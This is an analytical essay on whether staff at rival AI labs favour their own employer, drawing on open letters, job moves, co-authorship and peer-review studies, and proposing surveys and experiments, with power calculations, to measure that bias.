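Employees' support for a rival means more when their own company could profit from the rival's dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided." Altman wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but the same week OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, on terms the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic.

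The title sounds like a statement of shared identity. OpenAI was well placed to win the work that Anthropic lost, so its employees who signed were defending a competitor at some possible cost to their own company. *Pacing the Frontier* did not require anyone at OpenAI to take a comparable risk.

But 70 people were less than 2 percent of OpenAI's staff. They may also have signed because they opposed autonomous weapons whichever company built them, or because the Pentagon could make the same demand of OpenAI next. When they signed, they may have thought Altman agreed with them. A person can admire Anthropic's position on weapons while thinking its safety tests are no better than OpenAI's.

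The deal also shows that this kind of solidarity may have little influence on a company. That week, Anthropic's leaders would have learned that some people at OpenAI were on their side and that OpenAI would take the contract anyway. If they trusted OpenAI less afterward, the friendlier attitude of 70 employees would hardly have made up for it.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. OpenAI uses that term for AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious," and people at OpenAI would have to decide whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind qualified. Staff who defined safety as OpenAI's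 own approach might never conclude that any rival qualified.

### Changing employers

Movement between labs has mostly been in one direction. Fortune reported in 2025 that, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. No comparable figures for 2026 seem to have come out.

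Anthropic also kept a larger share of its staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives SignalFire's figures for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic still employed 80 percent of its hires two years after they joined, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

The ratios don't show which lab engineers consider safest, because they cover engineers in general, and a growing company hires more people from everywhere. According to Palazzolo, Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000 in May 2026. The labs also differ in size. If the figure of 8 to 1 counts people who moved, and OpenAI had, for example, three times as many engineers as Anthropic, then an engineer at OpenAI would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an engineer at Anthropic.

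People also move for reasons that have little to do with safety. genaipod argues in *All at One Company* that some people who gave up senior titles to join Anthropic in 2026 wanted to be close to the strongest models and the people building them. They didn't give up much money, since base salaries for technical staff were typically $300,000 to $405,000, not counting shares.

Two alignment researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 spoke very differently about the lab they had left. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team that worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August to concentrate on alignment, but wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in that work. Schulman left Anthropic after about six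 months and is now chief scientist at a third lab, Thinking Machines.

Leike's and Schulman's moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would look identical in SignalFire's data, but the two probably told people at Anthropic quite different things about OpenAI. Leike published the criticism of OpenAI before announcing the new job, so loyalty to Anthropic probably doesn't explain it, although Leike may already have been considering the move.

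The direction of the moves also affects what each lab's staff can learn about the other lab. Anthropic's staff can ask many colleagues about OpenAI, but those colleagues all decided to leave it, some of them years ago. Their stories may be accurate and still give a worse impression than a random sample of OpenAI's staff would. Fewer people at OpenAI have worked at Anthropic, so OpenAI's staff depend more on friends who left for Anthropic, and those friends have reason to speak well of the place they chose.

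Anthropic began with such a departure. All seven of its co-founders came from OpenAI, and Guo, Ao and colleagues, in a Contrary Research profile of the company, attribute the split to tension over ethics and safety. The founders knew OpenAI's people very well, yet the two labs are among the fiercest rivals in the industry, which suggests that familiarity doesn't reliably make people fair or friendly to another group. But the founders had unusually strong reasons to leave, so ordinary job changes may well do more good.

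Job moves can also reduce the number of friendships between labs. In *Anthropic Keeps Winning the People, and That Is the Real Race*, Jitendra describes star researchers as magnets who bring their collaborators with them. When one researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, several friendships then cross company lines. If the friends follow, those friendships are inside one company again, and OpenAI has lost the people who knew most about Anthropic.

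### Papers, workshops and training

Some safety staff at rival labs met before they had an employer to defend, and may have known each other for years by the time they were hired. MATS, a research training program, pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors from several labs and nonprofits, and its graduates go on to work at different labs. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also holds workshops where alignment researchers from competing companies meet each other and academics.

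Staff at different labs also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities, nonprofits and the British government's AI institute. More than a dozen of them are also on akrolsmir's list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* a year later. Cooperation of this kind seems to involve many of the same people each time.

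This shared authorship may be only weak evidence of a cross-cutting membership. The authors mostly held senior positions in a small field, so they would tend to appear on any list of important names. A paper can also have 40 authors without all of them working closely together, since many can contribute by commenting on a draft. Studying co-authors who spent a year running an experiment together would better test whether joint research changes how people see a rival lab.

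Researchers who already respect people at other labs may be more likely to write with them. To tell whether a joint project itself changes authors' views, someone would have to compare their views before and after it with those of similar researchers who weren't invited.

The best-known study of the wider community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one community around AI safety. Its members share online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations.

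If Ahmed and colleagues are right, many safety staff had a shared identity before they were hired, so they don't need a joint evaluation to create one, and further contact would be less useful for that purpose. It would also mean that a strong shared identity already coexists with the present rivalry between labs, at least among people who belong to this community.

Ahmed and colleagues criticize how the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other. For favoritism, the danger is that members agree too easily on what counts as good safety work. Two researchers from different labs who trained in the same program may apply a shared standard fairly to each other's tests and still overrate both labs' tests, because neither knows anyone who rejects the standard. Someone who works on discrimination by AI systems, for example, might rate both labs' tests lower.

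Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to measure how staff at one lab rate another, so their study can't show whether community members are less biased than other employees. It does suggest comparing employees who came through the community with those from ordinary engineering jobs.

Staff of different labs may avoid working together because of antitrust risk rather than hostility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes concern within labs that working with competitors could draw antitrust scrutiny. A Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

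### Attacks on rivals and contests for staff

Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top researchers at AI labs also work under largely freewheeling policies that let them "trash rivals" on X. Few other industries let their engineers do this, and a public insult reaches many more people at the rival company than a friendly conversation at a workshop.

Lab staff can judge a competitor harshly without being biased. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible," and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless." Both had a point, since the safety documents were in fact missing. Barak also admitted that he had hesitated to comment because xAI was a competitor.

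Marks added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their own releases but at least did something to assess safety and document the results. This put Anthropic and two of its rivals on one side and xAI on the other, as might happen if the three labs had merged into one group and xAI had become the new outsider. It could equally be a fair description of what the four companies had published. We would need to see how Marks reacted when one of the three labs left something out to know which explanation is right.

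The same companies aren't always on the same side. According to the programmer Willison, Anthropic was notably absent from a separate open letter, shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. If the labs keep regrouping from one issue to the next, then by Coser's argument no single division should become as bitter as it would if every dispute divided them the same way.

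The contest for researchers comes closer to Sherif's tournament, because a researcher who joins one lab is lost to another. OODA Loop recounts that in 2025 Zuckerberg personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers Meta hadn't approached. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

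Such offers probably cause more anger between the labs' executives than between their engineers. A rival's offer is flattering to the person who gets it, and colleagues who don't get one may still see their pay rise. An offer also shows respect for the person's work, though not for their lab. A company can spend heavily to hire a competitor's safety researcher because it thinks the competitor is wasting that person's talent.

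### Turning on one's own employer

A fair number of lab staff criticize their employer, contrary to what own-lab favoritism would predict. Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee in July 2026 and resigned within about six weeks, publicly condemning the company's safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns.

Coxon's time at OpenAI may have contributed to the criticism, but not simply by making Anthropic look worse, since Coxon condemned both companies. The colleagues are a better sign that people can become critical of their lab without a contact program. They saw Anthropic's conduct every day and had more to lose than someone who was already leaving.

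Researchers at OpenAI have voiced similar dissent. Curi describes some who openly criticized a pro-AI political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding. Brockman later dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states, although OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology.

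Staff did not need a friendlier view of rivals to do any of this. If the main problem is that staff overrate their own lab, open argument inside the company addresses it directly. People who are used to disagreeing with their employer about political donations and regulation may find it easier to disagree about the quality of safety tests too, though the subjects are different.

Someone who criticizes their own lab may still be biased in its favor. An employee could rate their lab 4 out of 10 and every rival 2, when all deserve a 4. Marks, who backed some criticism of Anthropic, also cited fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear may be justified, but it shows that someone can be disappointed with their employer and still distrust its rivals.

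The dissenters who become known are also unusual. As Curi points out, the best researchers are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, and most of them could find another job within days. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the company may hold the same views and keep quiet. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so anonymously, even though the letter was consistent with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements.

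On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interprets the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent. If the allegation is correct, the employees' opinions may have had little to do with the firings. Either way, staff who heard about them may have become more careful about what they told friends at other labs.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab" had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. This was one of the more evenhanded judgments because he judged OpenAI and its competitors by the same standard, though he could still believe that OpenAI was closest to meeting it.

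## How the effect could be measured among lab staff

Open letters, joint tests and job moves show what lab staff do, but not whether cooperation changed how they judge each other. Nobody asked the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* to rate rival labs beforehand. Measuring a change would take surveys and experiments designed for the purpose.

### Questions about identity

The simplest measure of a shared identity comes from the 1989 winter survival experiment. Gaertner and colleagues asked students whether the session had felt like "one group, two groups, or separate individuals." The students also rated how much it had felt like each, from 1 to 7.

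The ratings of each description are more informative than the choice among them. In the sessions that kept the trios apart, most students chose "two groups", yet their average rating for "one group" was 3.72, not far below the 4.35 for "two groups". Many students evidently felt that both descriptions partly fit. A lab survey should therefore use the ratings and add a fourth description, "two groups on the same team", to capture a dual identity.

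A second set of questions would measure how strongly people identify with their employer and with their field. Stone and Crisp, in *Superordinate and subgroup identification*, treat attachment to the larger group and attachment to the smaller group as separate quantities. Staff could rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that "working at this company is an important part of who I am", and do the same for "working on AI safety". Asking which matters more would force people who feel strongly about both to choose.

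These questions should come after any ratings of the labs. Hornsey and Hogg found that drawing attention to an identity was enough to change bias, so a survey that opened with questions about loyalty to the company could produce some of the favoritism it was meant to measure.

### A table of ratings

Researchers could measure favoritism by asking staff at each lab to rate every lab, including their own, on something specific, such as how thoroughly it tests models before release. Here is an example with invented average ratings out of 10.

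| Who is rating | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Own lab minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Staff of B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Staff of C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |

The last column overstates the bias at A, where the gap is largest, and understates it at C, where the gap is close to zero. Staff at B and C also rate A above the other rival, so part of the gap at A is agreement with outsiders. C's staff are harsh raters who make an exception for themselves.

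The other cells make it possible to correct for both. C's staff give A two points less than B's staff do, which suggests that they use a stricter standard. B's staff give C a 5, so by that stricter standard C should get a 3. C's staff give it a 5, which is two points of favoritism. The same calculation gives one point for A's staff and two for B's. In general, if $r_{ij}$ is the rating that staff of lab *i* give lab *j*, and *k* is the third lab, then

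$$\text{favoritism}_i = r_{ii} - (r_{ij} + r_{ki} - r_{kj})$$

Measuring the effect requires at least three labs, because with two, the results show only the sum of both staffs' favoritism. A study of a joint evaluation between OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore also survey staff at Google DeepMind, even if they had no part in the evaluation.

The table doesn't separate favoritism from inside knowledge, since C's staff may know about careful tests that C never published. It also doesn't show whether people overrate their own lab or underrate rivals, because someone who takes a point off every rival gives the same ratings as a strict rater who is generous to their own lab. It would help to have everyone also rate a written description of an imaginary lab. If C's staff rate the imaginary lab as others do but mark real rivals down, they are being unfair to the rivals.

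*Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?* (Thelwall, Weigert and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar comparison with countries in place of labs. It uses reviews from F1000Research, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reports. It first checks how well authors from each country did and how lenient each country's reviewers were, then compares how reviewers from the author's country and from elsewhere judged the articles.

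Reviewers rated authors from their own country more favorably in 16 of the 20 countries with the most articles, but the difference was statistically significant only for Egypt. Egyptian reviewers gave full approval, a score of 3, to all 15 Egyptian articles for which they wrote the first review, while reviewers from other countries gave an average score of 2.29. Thelwall and colleagues read some of the disputed reviews and found two cases in which a foreign reviewer had made a good argument against approval. Outside experts could do the same with the safety reports on which two labs' staff disagree most.

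Researchers could test accuracy more directly by asking staff to estimate, for example, the chance that outside testers will get past the safeguards of each lab's next model within a week. The test results would then show who was too optimistic about their own lab.

### The same document under different names

Researchers could give staff the same safety report with different labs' names on it. The closest precedents come from scientific peer review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference in which each of the 500 submitted papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not.

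When reviewers could see authors' names, the odds of a favorable review for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook were multiplied by 2.10, which would turn a 30 percent chance into about 47 percent. In a similar experiment with 657 conference papers, Uchida (2025) found that hiding names narrowed the gaps in scores between students and other authors and between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. Uchida also tracked the papers for five years and found that those selected without names were of comparable quality.

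Names don't always matter this much. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists rated abstracts that the researchers had attributed to different countries and universities. The attribution made little difference to their ratings.

These experiments mostly measured deference to prestige, which reviewers at any institution can share. Such deference may be sensible. Inside Higher Ed describes a study that found that some journals favored affiliated authors, but notes that editors who can't assess every paper may be using affiliation as a signal of quality. Own-lab favoritism would be the extra credit that Anthropic's staff give a report with Anthropic's name on it, compared with the credit OpenAI's staff give the same report with the same name.

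Conferences can't easily measure favoritism toward one's own lab, because they try to keep people from reviewing their colleagues' work. The nearest substitute is shared nationality. In the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, seeing authors' names multiplied the odds of a favorable review by 1.15 when the paper came from the reviewer's own country, though the true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.71 to 1.86.

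*Lack of peer reviewer diversity advantages scientists from wealthier countries*, a much larger study of 204,718 submissions to 60 journals, found clearer favoritism. When two people reviewed the same manuscript, the one from the author's country was 4.78 percentage points more likely to be positive. Hiding the authors' names did not significantly reduce this difference, which is a problem for this design.

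The reviewers may have guessed where a manuscript came from, or they may have liked work that resembled their own. Lab staff could do either. An OpenAI researcher might prefer a report that follows OpenAI's methods even if it is unnamed, as the ingroup projection model would predict. Changing the name on a report measures only favoritism based on the name, so researchers would also need unnamed reports written in each lab's usual style. They should also ask readers whether they recognized the source. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) describes the organizers of another computer science conference doing this.

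Using false names also means deceiving the readers. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out lying to any participant, and safety researchers who discovered the deception might not take part in another study. Experimenters could avoid this by using an unpublished report by people from several labs. They could truthfully tell one reader that it was by "researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere" and another that it was by "researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere", though adding "and elsewhere" would probably weaken the effect of the lab's name.

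The design also doesn't measure what people choose to read. At the 2017 conference, reviewers who saw names volunteered to review about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who didn't, and they favored papers from top universities and companies. A researcher might judge a rival's report fairly when given it to read but never choose to open one.

### Before and after a joint exercise

The experiment with names could show whether favoritism exists. To learn whether cooperation reduces it, researchers could survey staff before and after a joint evaluation, including both participants and colleagues who did not take part. Suppose participants' average rating of the rival rises from 5.0 to 5.6, while their colleagues' average rises from 5.0 to 5.4 because the rival published a good safety report in the meantime. Only 0.2 points of the participants' increase would then be attributed to the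 joint evaluation.

The main weakness of comparing participants with their colleagues is that managers choose the participants, or people volunteer, and either group might have come to see the rival lab more favorably anyway. If there are more suitable people than places, the labs could choose participants at random. Participants will also tell their colleagues about the exercise, which will soon affect the colleagues too and make the exercise look less effective than it was.

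Researchers could use the labs' planned standards body to measure the effect, but they would need to collect the "before" ratings by the time it launches. It is already too late to get these ratings from the people drafting the plan, though most of the staff who would later work with the body could still provide them.

### Random pairs at workshops

Workshop organizers could randomly pair some attendees with a person from a rival lab and others with a colleague from their own, for a task that takes several days. Because the pairing is random, a later difference in ratings between the two groups would be good evidence that contact with the rival lab caused it. Organizers could first group people by specialty, so that partners understood each other's work.

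A comparison with same-lab pairs could mislead because working with a colleague may itself increase favoritism, much as the single-religion computer classes in Nigeria increased discrimination. A third group of attendees should therefore work alone, although this means recruiting more people. Attendees also meet people from other labs at dinner, which would shrink the difference between the groups. They are probably also friendlier to rivals than colleagues who don't attend.

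In a fellowship, newcomers who don't yet work for a lab could be paired at random with mentors from different labs. If they come to rate their mentor's lab more highly than other fellows do, then favoritism can begin before someone has a salary or shares to protect.

### People who change employer

Researchers could also follow people who move between labs and ask them to rate both labs every year. The ratings would show whether these people came to favor their new lab.

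If people who switch labs changed their opinions of the two labs, the change would be hard to interpret, because people often leave after losing faith in their employer and learn a lot about the new lab after they arrive. The best time to ask them would be in the weeks between accepting an offer and starting work, when they have a new loyalty but haven't yet seen the new lab from the inside. Noncompete clauses like those reported at Google DeepMind would make this period unusually long. Ratings of a third lab, where they have never worked, would show whether their standards had changed in general.

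Nobody knows in advance who will leave, so researchers would have to survey many people to catch a few moves. Most of those moves would probably be in one direction, toward Anthropic.

### How many people a study would need

Pettigrew and Tropp's average correlation of −.21 between contact and prejudice is equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between people with and without contact:

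$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.42}{0.978} \approx 0.43$$

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For an effect of 0.43, that is 85 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, to 340.

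People who work in the same team influence each other, so ten teammates provide less information than ten strangers. Gaertner and colleagues dealt with this by using the 60 groups, rather than the 360 students, as the unit of analysis. If researchers assign lab staff in teams of ten, and the ratings within a team correlate at 0.1, they need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many people as they would if they assigned staff individually.

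| Assumed effect, in standard deviations | People per group, assigned one by one | People per group, assigned in teams of ten | Total in both groups, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (Pettigrew and Tropp's average) | 85 | 162 | 324 |
| 0.215 (half of that) | 340 | 646 | 1,292 |
| 0.08 (Lowe's average for contact alone) | about 2,450 | about 4,660 | about 9,320 |

There may be too few safety staff to measure the effect. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, in the March article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Detecting even the largest effect in the table would take nearly all of them if they worked in teams, and detecting the middle one would take more than three times as many people as Olson counted.

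The number of safety staff depends heavily on who qualifies. Mentat counts roughly 200 at OpenAI, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 15 there and 30 at Google DeepMind. The analysis covers teams working full-time on technical safety research, and commenters thought its estimate was too low. It puts the whole field, including nonprofits and universities, at about 1,100 people. The labs have grown since both counts, but probably not enough to detect the smallest effect in the table among safety staff alone.

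Surveying people before a project as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts that number roughly in half. Organizers could also pool data from several years of workshops if they asked the same questions each time. Including engineers outside safety teams would add thousands more people, but most of them know less about safety work, so the results might not apply to safety staff.

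Researchers would learn very little from a single small exercise. With 30 participants and 30 colleagues for comparison, they would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.215, even if they assigned people individually. If they found no effect, cooperation might still have worked.

The experiment with names is the most practical, because each person can serve as their own comparison. Suppose equal numbers of staff from two labs each rate one report under their own lab's name and a similar one under the rival's. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 170 people in total would be enough to detect favoritism of 0.215 standard deviations. Individual ratings of technical work are noisy, so each reader should rate several reports. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* describes a study in which fewer than half of the papers rated highest with names visible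 were also rated highest without them. The experiment could show whether there is any favoritism to reduce, but not whether cooperation helps. The labs could run it without sharing a model or signing a contract with each other.
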